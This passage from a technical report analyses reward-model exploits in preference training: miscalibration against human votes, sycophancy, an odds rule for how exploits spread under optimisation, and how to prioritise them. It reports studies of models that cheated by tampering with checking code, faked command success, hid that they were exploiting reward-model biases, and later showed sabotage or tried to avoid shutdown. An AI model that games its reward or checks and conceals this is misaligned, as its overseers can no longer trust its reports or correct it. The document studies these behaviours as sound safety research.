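| Feature | Reward model skew | Human skew | Miscalibration | Rater agreement | Miscalibration from vote noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% to 15% | 80.7% | At least 17% |
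| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% | 85.7% | At least 8% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% | 77.3% | At least 28% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below about 44% | 71.9% | Up to 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below human | About 50% | 40.6% | 74.1% | Up to 50% |

They also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. Across the five features, the correlation averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so more of a feature tended to help a response with the reward model and hurt it slightly with people.

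With only 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a rate p is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100), or 10 percentage points when p is near 50% and 7 points when it is near 15%. Averaging over the four reward models barely narrows this, because all four were tested on the same pairs and votes. Cutting the margin to 5 points at p = 50% would take about 385 pairs.

Noise in the votes also adds disagreement. Suppose each voter has a chance q of picking the response that the wider pool prefers. Bharadwaj and colleagues report average agreement, counting a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as 2/3. With three voters, that average should equal 1 − q(1 − q), and the chance that the majority is wrong is (1 − q)²(1 + 2q). For vagueness, agreement of 85.7% implies a q of about 0.83 and a wrong majority on 8% of pairs. A reward model that matched the wider pool perfectly would therefore still show 8% miscalibration.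 This is a minimum because the calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If some are easy and others are toss-ups, the same agreement implies more wrong majorities.

Three people tossing coins would agree unanimously a quarter of the time and score 75% on this measure. Agreement on sycophancy and length was slightly lower, which is possible because voters could also choose a tie. The votes on length leaned toward the shorter response overall. The votes on sycophancy look much like coin tosses, so any reward model, good or bad, would disagree with them about half the time.

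For lists, the reward models disagree with people no more than noise in the votes would produce, so the results give no sign that the models favor the wrong side.

The gap for vagueness is far too large to be noise. The questions needed expertise, so three of the paper's authors cast those votes, and their judgment is closer to an intended standard than to the taste of the raters behind a typical dataset. The gap therefore shows that the reward models depart from expert judgment (m − s). It doesn't show which part of the split is responsible, because ordinary raters might have liked the vague answers too.

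For jargon, paid online workers in the United States and Britain preferred the plainer answer in about four pairs out of five, while the reward models were close to neutral. A catalogue entry titled "Prefers jargon" would misdescribe this, because the reward models only fail to penalize jargon as the voters did.

### Why equal skews don't prove faithfulness

People and a reward model can prefer agreeable answers equally often and still disagree on every pair, so similar skews don't establish Bharadwaj and colleagues' conclusion that the reward models' preference for agreeable answers mirrors people's. If people prefer the agreeable answer in the first 50 of 100 pairs and the reward model prefers it in the other 50, both skews are 50% and the miscalibration rate is 100%. If each picks at random, both skews are still about 50%, and the miscalibration rate is about 50%. The observed rate of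 40.6% is closer to the rate for random choice than to the 0% of full agreement.

That doesn't prove reward model error either, because the votes were so noisy. If people are evenly split on every pair, h is always zero, and an accurate reward model should give the two answers nearly equal scores. Which answer scores slightly higher is then an accident. The size of the gap is more informative. If people are evenly split but the reward model often scores one answer two points above the other, it is in error even if its skew is exactly 50%. The developer can convert each gap into a predicted vote share with the Bradley-Terry formula and compare the predictions with the votes. Neither skew nor miscalibration includes this comparison.

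A developer who wants to know only the raters' average lean learns the most from one vote on each of 300 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points. Comparing individual pairs instead takes many votes on each. With a q of 0.65, the majority among three votes is wrong 28% of the time, and the majority among nine is still wrong 17% of the time. These figures assume independent votes, and the shared working conditions that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe could make a large panel less informative than its size suggests.

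In 2023, Sharma and colleagues ran nearly the full test for sycophancy, with truth as the standard. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model then used for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

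On the explained corrections, people and the reward model weakened in the same direction, which suggests a flaw in what people reward when they can't check a claim. The workers never voted on the bare corrections, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95%, and it can't be assigned to either cause. Claude 2 is long out of date, but the design is still worth copying.

### Tracing the feature in the training labels

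Matched pairs show what people prefer now. A second test uses the recorded preferences. The developer finds the training pairs in which only one response has the feature and counts how often that response won. The Skywork shares given earlier, 65.5% for lists and 54.4% for jargon, were calculated this way.

Such a count is ambiguous on its own but more useful alongside the matched pairs:

- If the feature wins in the training labels but the original raters don't favor it in matched pairs, the reward model probably learned a spurious correlation.
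- If it wins in both, the reward model is probably reproducing a real preference.
- If it wins in neither and the reward model still favors it, the score probably comes from extrapolation, and the developer should check how often the feature appears in the training data at all.

The test also requires knowing who the labelers were. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork choices as human, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, who assembled the collection, list the source of every label:

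| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| Humans | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

For the ArmoRM pairs, a language model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the highest and lowest scorers became the preferred and rejected responses. In 6,709 of the pairs in the human share, the label is about safety, so a refusal counts as preferred if the prompt was harmful, and compliance counts as preferred if it was benign. Only the other 7,221 pairs in that share, about 9% of the collection, rest on human ratings of how helpful a response was. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested used a later version of the collection with about 5,000 fewer pairs. Nearly all the removed pairs came from the ArmoRM portion, so the proportions are similar.

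Reward model error is a departure from the raters who made the training labels, and here the main rater is ArmoRM. The online workers who rejected jargon were a different group. Jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training labels, and the reward models trained on them are roughly neutral about it, as we would expect if they faithfully modeled an indifferent labeler. On this reading, a good part of the miscalibration on jargon comes from ArmoRM's preferences and would remain even after perfect training on the same labels. Scoring the 100 jargon pairs with ArmoRM would help settle the question, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not include it among the models they tested.

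Simple counts mix the effect of a feature with the effects of everything that accompanies it. Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem with a regression. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a model that predicts the human choice from all 23 features at once. It predicted 71.3% of held-out pairs correctly, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. The regression controls only for the listed features, so an unlisted one could still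 explain an apparent effect.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* re-examines the question with three datasets and also examines whether the user was right. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user, on a scale from 0 to 6. The preferred response agreed more than the rejected one in a larger share of pairs than it agreed less, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

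In many cases the preferred responses agreed with users who were right. When users were wrong, the results varied by dataset. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer therefore can't rely on someone else's data to judge whether their own favors sycophancy, and a count of agreement that ignores whether the user was right will mix good judgment with flattery.

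### Shortcuts

Collecting human votes is the slow and expensive part of the test, but replacing them with a language model's judgments could produce the wrong verdict on sycophancy. The language models in the Bharadwaj study preferred flattery far more strongly than people did. A developer who used them in place of human raters would overestimate how much raters like flattery, and would wrongly attribute the reward model's excess to the raters.

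Language models are safer as judges of the intended standard, provided they are given the standard and the relevant facts. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* checks the user's claim before judging the response. It matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples and the agreed labels of five experts on 93% of 99 others. Those figures apply to one narrow question, so a developer would need a similar comparison with human labels for each new standard.

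Another shortcut, which needs no votes, is to train several reward models on the same preferences, changing only the random starting point or the order of the data, and score the matched pairs with each. If the models disagree about a feature, the preferences evidently didn't determine its score, and at least some of the models are wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because all of the models would learn the same spurious correlations as well as the same raters' tastes. The four reward models in the Bharadwaj study had the same training data, so their agreement is little evidence about human taste. Ensembles are therefore useful for finding likely errors early, but they can't rule out an error in the reward model.

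The newest shortcut automates the search for features. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to compare two responses and propose specific behaviors that might explain the gap in their reward-model scores, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." For each proposal, another model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Both passing and failing proposals then serve as training examples for the model that proposed them.

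Requiring both edits to work gives some protection against the rewriting problem. A rewriter that polishes everything would tend to raise the score both when adding the behavior and when removing it, and the proposal would then fail. After training, 38% to 48% of proposals passed, depending on the reward model and the explainer. But the test ignores how much the scores change. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of all proposals would pass, so success on one pair of responses is weak evidence. A developer should repeat the edits on other prompts before adding the behavior to a catalogue.

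He and colleagues used 50 response pairs scored by one reward model to identify six suspected exploits, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and restating the user's own details. They then used these exploits to build training data for correcting reward models. But a language model decided which behaviors were unrelated to quality, and one of the six is adding precise ranges of uncertainty. Some readers want such ranges in a forecast, and a well-founded range might deserve credit under a careful standard. The method provides m quickly, including for features nobody had thought to test, but h still has to come from the raters and s from judges who apply the standard.

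## How easily a real training run would reach an exploit

Some exploits in a catalogue would never appear in a policy that people use, because a probing run optimizes much harder than a production run. *Reachability* is how likely a production run is to reach an exploit before the run stops. It depends on how often the reference policy already produces the exploit, how much the exploit adds to the score, and how strongly the run optimizes. A simple formula combines these three factors for an idealized run, and experiments show where real runs depart from it.

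### The odds rule

The rule follows from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights each response's reference probability by e^(score/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the best policy, so the score minus β × log(new probability / reference probability) must be the same for every response to a prompt. Solving for the new probability gives the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution.

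Now divide the responses to a prompt into those that show a behavior and those that don't. Suppose the scores in the two groups are spread in the same way, except that the behavior adds a constant g. The first group then carries an extra factor of e^(g/β), and everything else cancels:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(g/β)

For example, suppose that 55% of the time, raters prefer the response that agrees with a user's false belief, and the reward model has learned this rate exactly. By the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement then adds 0.20 to the score. If the reference policy agrees in 10% of its responses, the odds of agreement are 1 to 9. Training with β = 0.1 multiplies these odds by 7.4, which raises agreement to about 45%. With β = 0.05, the multiplier is 55 and agreement rises to about 86%.

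The raters preferred agreement to correction only slightly, by 55 to 45, and the reward model reproduced that preference faithfully. Optimization turned it into a policy that agrees 86% of the time, because the rule raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power, which gives the chance that ten independent raters all choose agreement divided by the chance that all ten choose correction.

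The table shows how often the ideal policy would produce a behavior that adds 0.20 to the score.

| Share under the reference policy | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% | 96% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 0.005% | 2% |

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores. If the training code halves all scores to standardize them, the gap in the example shrinks to 0.10, and agreement reaches only 23% at β = 0.1.

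*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the ideal policy keeps only the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce. Under the odds rule, an exploit with any constant gain, however small, then appears in all of the policy's responses. An exploit's *prevalence* (the share of a policy's responses that show it) at the end of a probing run with β = 0 is therefore a poor guide to its prevalence in production.

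### When the gain varies

Real behaviors don't add the same amount to every response. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. They use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a large β in their paper means strong optimization. In the convention used here, their theorem is:

change in prevalence = Cov(A, e^(score/β)) / average of e^(score/β)

A is 1 if a response shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, and the covariance and average are taken over the reference policy's responses to one prompt. The behavior spreads if it is more common among the responses with the largest exponential weights. Equivalently, the odds of the behavior are multiplied by M₁/M₀, where M₁ is the average of e^(score/β) among responses with the behavior and M₀ is the average among the others. If the gain is a constant g, this ratio is e^(g/β), as in the odds rule. Shapira and colleagues use M₁/M₀ to set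 the size of a penalty on agreement.

When optimization is weak, only the average scores matter. If p is the behavior's starting share, its share changes by roughly p(1 − p) × (average score gap)/β, so the behavior spreads if responses that show it score higher on average (the *mean-gap condition*). In the agreement example, this approximation gets the direction right but increasingly underestimates the size of the change as β falls. At β = 1 it predicts a rise of 1.8 percentage points, close to the exact 1.9. At β = 0.1 it predicts 18 points, while the odds rule gives 35.

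Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor p(1 − p) that amplification is effectively eliminated when the reference policy's probability p of the behavior is close enough to 0 or 1, but this holds only under moderate optimization pressure. In the table above, a behavior that starts at 1% still reaches 99.6% at β = 0.02, because the rest of the formula grows as β falls.

Strong optimization can even reverse the direction of the change. In an example with invented numbers that mirrors one of Shapira and colleagues' counterexamples, every correcting answer scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Agreement therefore scores 0.97 lower on average. If 10% of responses agree before training, the ideal policy agrees in under 5% of its responses at β = 1 and in nearly all of them at β = 0.1. Agreement rises above its starting rate once β falls below about 0.45.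 An average score gain can hide this reversal, so the catalogue should also record the gains of individual examples, especially the highest.

### Agreement with false beliefs

Under ideal conditions, a reward model learns its raters' average bias toward agreement. The mean-gap condition then implies that even weak optimization makes the policy agree more.

Votes may not predict the reward model's scores if no assignment of one score to each response can reproduce those votes. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the raters' average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower. A developer should therefore measure the score gap on the reward model itself rather than infer it from the votes.

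In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters rewarded agreement on similar shares of prompts, 30% to 40%. The researchers used separate instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers, and they acknowledge that a more encouraging style may explain part of the gap.

They then tested whether the gap predicts behavior, using best-of-n with a different language model. Drawing more answers increased agreement on prompts where agreement had the higher average score and reduced it on the others. A developer could apply this test to any catalogue entry before starting a production run, since best-of-n needs no training.

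A public checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the model it started from, even though the reward favored correction on most prompts. A mixture of prompts can produce this result. Suppose the model initially agrees 10% of the time on every prompt, and agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction on 35% of prompts and 0.5 less on the rest. At β = 0.1, agreement rises to 94% on the first group and nearly vanishes on the second, for an overall rate of 33%. The average reward difference is −0.15, from which the odds rule would predict a fall to about 2%. The developer should therefore apply the rule to each type of prompt before averaging the results.

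### Behaviors the policy rarely produces

The ideal policy takes account of every possible response, but a real run learns only from the responses it samples. Suppose an exploit appears once in a million responses and would add 1.4 to the score. At β = 0.1 the odds rule multiplies its odds by 1.2 million, so the ideal policy would show it in 55% of responses. A run of 200 steps with 512 responses per step draws only 102,400 responses. If the frequency stays at one in a million, the chance that the exploit appears at least once is:

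1 − (1 − 0.000001)^102,400 ≈ 10%

In nine runs out of ten, the exploit never occurs, so its high score never affects training. A run would need about 1,350 steps to have a 50% chance of producing the exploit at least once.

This estimate can be wrong in either direction. One appearance may not be enough, since a single response out of 100,000 moves the policy only slightly. But if training makes exact figures more common, invented citations may also become more common before the run has rewarded any.

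Reading samples can't confirm a frequency this low. If 3,000 responses from the reference policy contain no instance of an exploit, its true frequency could still be as high as 0.1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the same run would produce about 100 instances. Failing to find an exploit in a modest sample therefore gives little assurance that training won't reach it.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how the starting policy affects whether a model learns to cheat. Their models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and could cheat by changing the problem or the code that checks the answer. Of eight instruction-tuned models, two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned the models that hadn't cheated on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, of which 1.2% were cheats, and repeated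 the reinforcement learning. Cheating was still near zero when this second round began, but several models learned to cheat within 100 steps, and two reached rates of 80% to 90%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model still hardly cheated.

In a further test with three small models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that showed cheating: 5%, 10% or 20%. The models trained with 5% were the slowest to start cheating. For one model, all three versions ended with a cheating rate near 80%, so the share of cheating examples affected only how soon it reached that rate.

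Passing an automated check earns the full reward, far more than most stylistic changes earn from a preference reward model, so the rates may not carry over. The warning about fine-tuning data should still apply. Cheats got into that data because the filter kept every solution the checking code accepted. A developer who fine-tunes the reference policy on new data after the probing run should measure the starting frequencies again.

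### Behaviors that are hard to learn

How fast an exploit spreads also depends on what accompanies it and on how well the model can produce it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting exploits of known value. One language model scored responses against a written rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response showed a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a polite or reassuring closing, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following prompts and on health questions, in eight runs with one feature each.

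Six runs came to exploit the bonus, but at very different times:

| Prompts | Feature | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio with good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

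The last column covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. An odds ratio below 1 means the feature was less common among answers that did well on the rubric. Self-praise tended to come with poor answers, so training that favored good answers discouraged it. There were only six runs, but within each set of prompts, features with lower odds ratios always became common later. This fits the covariance theorem, in which a behavior spreads according to the total score of the responses that contain it, including but not limited to any bonus for the behavior itself.

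Most features became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps after exploitation began. The three-part format was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the format's difficulty. When they asked the untrained model directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of 300 attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the others.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 let the particular words reach 60% on health questions at step 100 instead of step 168, but the format reached 30% at about step 311 either way. Under the odds rule, a bonus more than three times as large should have made a large difference, so the rule leaves out some factor that affects how fast training can teach a behavior. It is less certain that this factor is difficulty, because the evidence comes from one feature. A 66% success rate seems like too small a handicap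 to cause such a large slowdown, and a rigid format may also have conflicted with what the prompts asked for.

The two runs without exploitation used polite closings on instruction-following prompts and the three-part format on health questions. Each feature did spread on the other set of prompts, with the same model and bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features failed to spread in those two runs because they were too rare, but they did not test this.

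### From the probing run to the production run

The probing run's own checkpoints probably give the best estimate of how often an exploit would appear in production. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping early, so a checkpoint should resemble the production policy if its KL divergence matches the level at which the production run will stop. In the invented catalogue entry on unsourced figures, the figures appeared in 2% of responses at the start, 9% when outside quality peaked and 71% at the end. A production run that stops near the peak would show them in roughly 9% of responses.

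The developer can also use the odds rule backwards to estimate β. Going from 2% to 9% multiplies the odds by 4.8, which matches a gain of 1.1 at a β of about 0.7. If several entries give similar values of β at the same checkpoint, the rule describes the run fairly well. An entry with a much higher β has spread more slowly than its score gain would suggest, as the three-part format did, and may still catch up in a longer run.

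No published method fully converts the results of a probing run to a production run. The adjustments below follow from the formulas and experiments above.

| What differs | How it changes the estimate |
|---|---|
| β | A higher β in production weakens every gain, and can reverse an exploit that depends on rare, very high scores |
| Number of steps | Fewer steps mean fewer samples, so rare exploits may never appear and hard ones stay uncommon |
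| Prompts | An exploit may spread on one kind of prompt and not on another, so each kind needs its own estimate, weighted by its share in production |
| Reference policy | New fine-tuning data can make an exploit more or less common at the start |
| Other rewards | Their bonuses and deductions must be added to the gain before applying the odds rule |
| Stopping rule | A divergence limit caps prevalence, while a quality check stops the run only if the exploit lowers the measured quality |

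Other rewards can greatly change the answer. If the production run halves the preference score's weight and adds a fact checker that deducts 0.3 for an unsourced figure, the gain of 1.1 becomes 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.25. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would then include unsourced figures in 20% of its responses, compared with over 99.9% for the preference score alone.

A divergence limit gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the scores. Raising a behavior from share p to share q costs at least this many nats:

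q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If a run can diverge from the reference policy by at most 2 nats per response, a behavior that starts at one in a million responses can't exceed about 18%, even if the run uses all of that divergence on it. A behavior that starts at 10% could reach 95%. A divergence limit is therefore weak protection against exploits that are already common in the reference policy.

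A probing run with a very low β can also miss exploits that a production run would find. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when rewards only mark answers as valid or invalid, a small β pushes training toward fewer and fewer outputs, because a real model can learn to repeat one valid answer more easily than it can match the ideal spread of valid answers. If preference training behaves the same way, one exploit may replace the others before anyone records them. Reading responses from earlier checkpoints or doing a second probing run at the production β would recover some of these exploits.

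## Frequency, severity and the order of work

A production run may be certain to reach an exploit that hardly matters and unlikely to reach one that would do great harm. To compare the two, a developer can multiply three estimates:

priority = chance that the production run reaches the exploit × prevalence if it does × harm per occurrence

Multiplying an exploit's frequency by its severity gives its expected harm per response. No published procedure appears to rank reward-model exploits this way, but this is an ordinary expected-value calculation.

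For this rule, prevalence has to be the share of answers that show the exploit at the point where the production run would stop. If that point is near the quality peak, where 9% of answers contain unsourced figures, using the 71% from the end of the probing run would overstate the problem about eightfold. Prevalence also depends on the mix of prompts. If unsourced figures appear in 30% of health answers and nowhere else, and health questions make up 4% of traffic, their prevalence is 1.2%.

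Multiplying the first two estimates can count the chance of reaching an exploit twice. If an exploit appears in one of five trial runs, in 5% of that run's responses, the chance of reaching it is about 0.2 and its prevalence is 5%. A developer who averages over all five runs gets a prevalence of 1%, which already includes the four runs without the exploit. Multiplying that by 0.2 would make the exploit look a fifth as important as it is.

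Harm needs a unit, and one option is to give the mildest entry a harm of 1 and express the others as multiples of it. If a reply that opens with "Okay" has a harm of 1 and an invented citation has a harm of 300, the developer would accept 300 such openings to prevent one invented citation. People will choose very different multiples, so it's worth asking several of them separately and recording the spread.

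An average harm can hide the worst cases. Suppose 1% of invented citations support medical advice and have a harm of 20,000, while the rest have a harm of 100. The average is about 300, but the medical citations account for two-thirds of it. The developer should split invented citations into two entries, one for those that support medical advice and one for the rest.

### Five exploits in order

All the estimates in this table are invented.

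| Exploit | Chance that the run reaches it | Prevalence if it does | Harm per occurrence | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 0.2 | 0.05 | 300 | 3.0 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0.3 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Nonsense text | 0.01 | 1 | 200 | 2.0 |
| "Okay" opening | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Lists that the standard endorses | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A different exploit ranks highest in each column of estimates. The "Okay" opening is the most likely to appear, nonsense text would be the most common if it appeared, and an invented citation does the most harm. A developer who only read the output of the probing run would probably start with the nonsense text.

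An error in a single estimate can change the order of the top three. Halving any one estimate for invented citations, such as cutting the harm from 300 to 150, lowers their priority to 1.5 and moves them from first place to third. Doubling the chance of nonsense text from 1% to 2% raises its priority to 4.0 and puts it first, and hardly any developer could tell those two chances apart. If each of the three estimates is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3. The top three entries differ by a factor of only 1.5, so they are effectively tied. The bottom two are more stable, since no single halving moves either of them up.

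When entries are this close, improving the estimates is more useful than deciding which comes first. A developer can easily improve the estimate for invented citations by taking the checkpoint nearest to the planned stopping point, asking it for sources on a few hundred questions and looking up every citation. The estimated 1% chance of nonsense text is much harder to improve, because checking it directly would take hundreds of training runs.

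The rule also ignores how soon somebody would notice the exploit. Anyone who read ten responses from a policy that produced only nonsense would stop its release, preventing nearly all of the harm in that entry. Invented citations are harder to notice because they look like real ones. At a prevalence of 5%, a sample of 50 responses has a 92% chance of containing at least one, but if readers recognize only one in ten, they have only a 22% chance of catching any.

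To account for this, the developer can multiply each priority by the share of the harm that would occur before anyone noticed and fixed the problem. If that share is 2% for nonsense text, its priority falls from 2.0 to 0.04. With a share of 50%, the "Okay" opening has a priority of 0.29 and ranks above nonsense text. Invented citations have a priority of 2.1 with a share of 70%, and flattery has a priority of 2.2 with a share of 90%. Flattery gets the highest share because the users it affects may enjoy it and have no reason to complain.

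### Harm that comes from repetition

Assigning a harm of 1 to an "Okay" opening makes sense only for a policy that uses it constantly. The counseling policy of Baldo and colleagues, for example, came to open about 60% of its replies that way. A single "Okay" opening does no harm, so the harm per occurrence depends on how often the policy uses it.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a conversation contains ten replies from the policy, and a user finds it mechanical if at least half of them open with the same word. If each reply opens that way independently with probability p, the share of mechanical conversations is:

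| Prevalence p | Conversations in which at least 5 of 10 replies open the same way |
|---|---|
| 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 83% |

Halving the prevalence of a repetitive habit from 60% to 30% removes more than four-fifths of its harm. For an exploit such as invented citations, halving the prevalence removes only half the harm, because each case does damage independently. A developer can therefore tolerate a repetitive habit at a low rate, and should estimate its harm at the prevalence expected in production.

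Repetition appears to account for much of the decline in MindEval scores during the counseling run. Each MindEval score is an average over five criteria. One of them, communication quality, covers natural phrasing and freedom from repeated phrases and templates. Between the best checkpoint and the last quarter of training, it fell by 0.77 points on the six-point scale, while the other four each fell by 0.12 to 0.25 points. About half of the total decline therefore came from the one criterion that directly penalizes formulaic replies. That criterion also covers formulas within a single reply, so its decline doesn't measure repetition alone.

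Baldo and colleagues also tried a run in which the policy wrote up to four replies per conversation and the reward model received the earlier ones as context. In principle, it could have given a lower score to a fourth "Okay" in a row. The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. A reward model that scores one conversation at a time also cannot detect a habit that spreads across conversations, as the word "galactic" did across the short stories in their other run.

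The stories also show that one exploit can do both kinds of harm. If a reader asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper and gets one about a galactic empire, that single response is already a failure. If the reader asked for science fiction, the problem appears only after several similar plots. Entries like this need two harm estimates, one for a single response and one for the repeated pattern.

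### Spread to other behavior

Training on one exploit may also make a policy more likely to use others, or to misbehave in unrelated ways. If so, the exploit's total harm is greater than the harm done by its own occurrences.

The most direct evidence about reward model biases comes from a model that researchers at Anthropic built for testing audits. The original had learned to exploit biases in reward models while hiding that it did so, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. They proceeded in three steps:

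1. They trained the model on invented documents that describe 52 reward model biases, such as a liking for unnecessary decimal places or for answers that end with film recommendations.
2. They trained it to prefer responses that exploit many of these biases over responses that exploit few. They held five biases out of this step by removing every example in which one of them could apply.
3. They trained it to conceal its objective under questioning.

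The researchers then wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, the five held out and five others. After the second step, the model exploited both groups more. It had therefore learned something more general than a list of habits, roughly "do what the reward model likes". After the third step, it kept exploiting the biases but almost never admitted to it, even when the questioner knew which biases to ask about.

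The documents in the first step had already described the held-out biases to the model, though. An ordinary policy finds exploits by trial and error, without such descriptions, and learning to open with "Okay" would not obviously lead it to recommend films. The result matters more for a policy trained on descriptions of reward model biases, which could happen if its training data included published catalogues of them.

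Most of the evidence about broader misbehavior comes from coding. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in coding environments where the models could pass the tests by cheating (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The models that learned to cheat also behaved badly on unrelated evaluations, including by committing sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. This result is known as "emergent misalignment".

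Attempts to reproduce the finding have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four public models and three planted cheats. In most runs the model learned to cheat, but broader misalignment appeared only in some models and evaluations. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one evaluation, but its average misalignment rate across all evaluations was about 13%. A comparison run with the same training but without the cheats also drifted slightly toward misalignment, so cheating doesn't account for all of that 13%.

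Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained two large public models on a wider range of coding tasks without telling them about any cheats. Both learned to cheat and also cheated on new tasks, mostly ones similar to the training tasks. One model replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success. But on the six evaluations from MacDiarmid and colleagues, misalignment stayed near zero, except on one test that one of the models already sometimes failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the difference may be partly due to the documents about cheating that the other two teams used in some of their experiments. A commenter on their post reports several earlier attempts that also failed to find the effect and were never published. If so, the effect is less common than it appears from published work.

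Policies trained on preferences pick up habits of style, which are far less serious than tampering with a test. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues studied behavior closer to tampering. They fine-tuned models on 1,073 short dialogues in which a user explains how the answer will be graded, for instance by its polite phrases, and the assistant writes a poor answer that scores well. They filtered out anything harmful or dishonest, but GPT-4.1 nevertheless began to give some alarming answers to unrelated questions, including fantasies of dictatorship and attempts to avoid being shut down. Training on only the coding dialogues did not have this effect, which required a wider variety of tasks, such as overoptimized poetry. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on mild exploits also carried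 over to exploits that required serious harm and evading oversight.

These fine-tuning results may not apply to a probing run either. The models learned from written examples rather than trial and error, and in the dialogues of Taylor and colleagues the user stated the grading rule openly. A policy that drifts toward "Okay" is not told the rule and may not represent what it does as gaming. Results also vary by model family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that GPT-OSS models trained on some coding exploits used others more often whether or not anyone asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

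None of these experiments trained a policy against a preference reward model and then measured broader misalignment, so they provide no figure for spread to enter in the harm column. However, Baldo and colleagues observed a milder kind of spread in such a policy. Their reward model scored only the finished story, but the share of the policy's private reasoning that named the online forum that the training prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

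For now, it is more honest to mark entries separately in the catalogue than to apply a multiplier. A developer could mark entries in which the policy's reasoning mentions the grader or the score, since that looks more like the deliberate exploitation in the coding studies than a verbal tic does. The probing run also produces a heavily optimized policy that the developer can evaluate for misalignment. This evaluation needs a control that has had just as much training without the exploits, because Golechha and colleagues saw drift in their comparison run.

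### Comparison with engineering and software security

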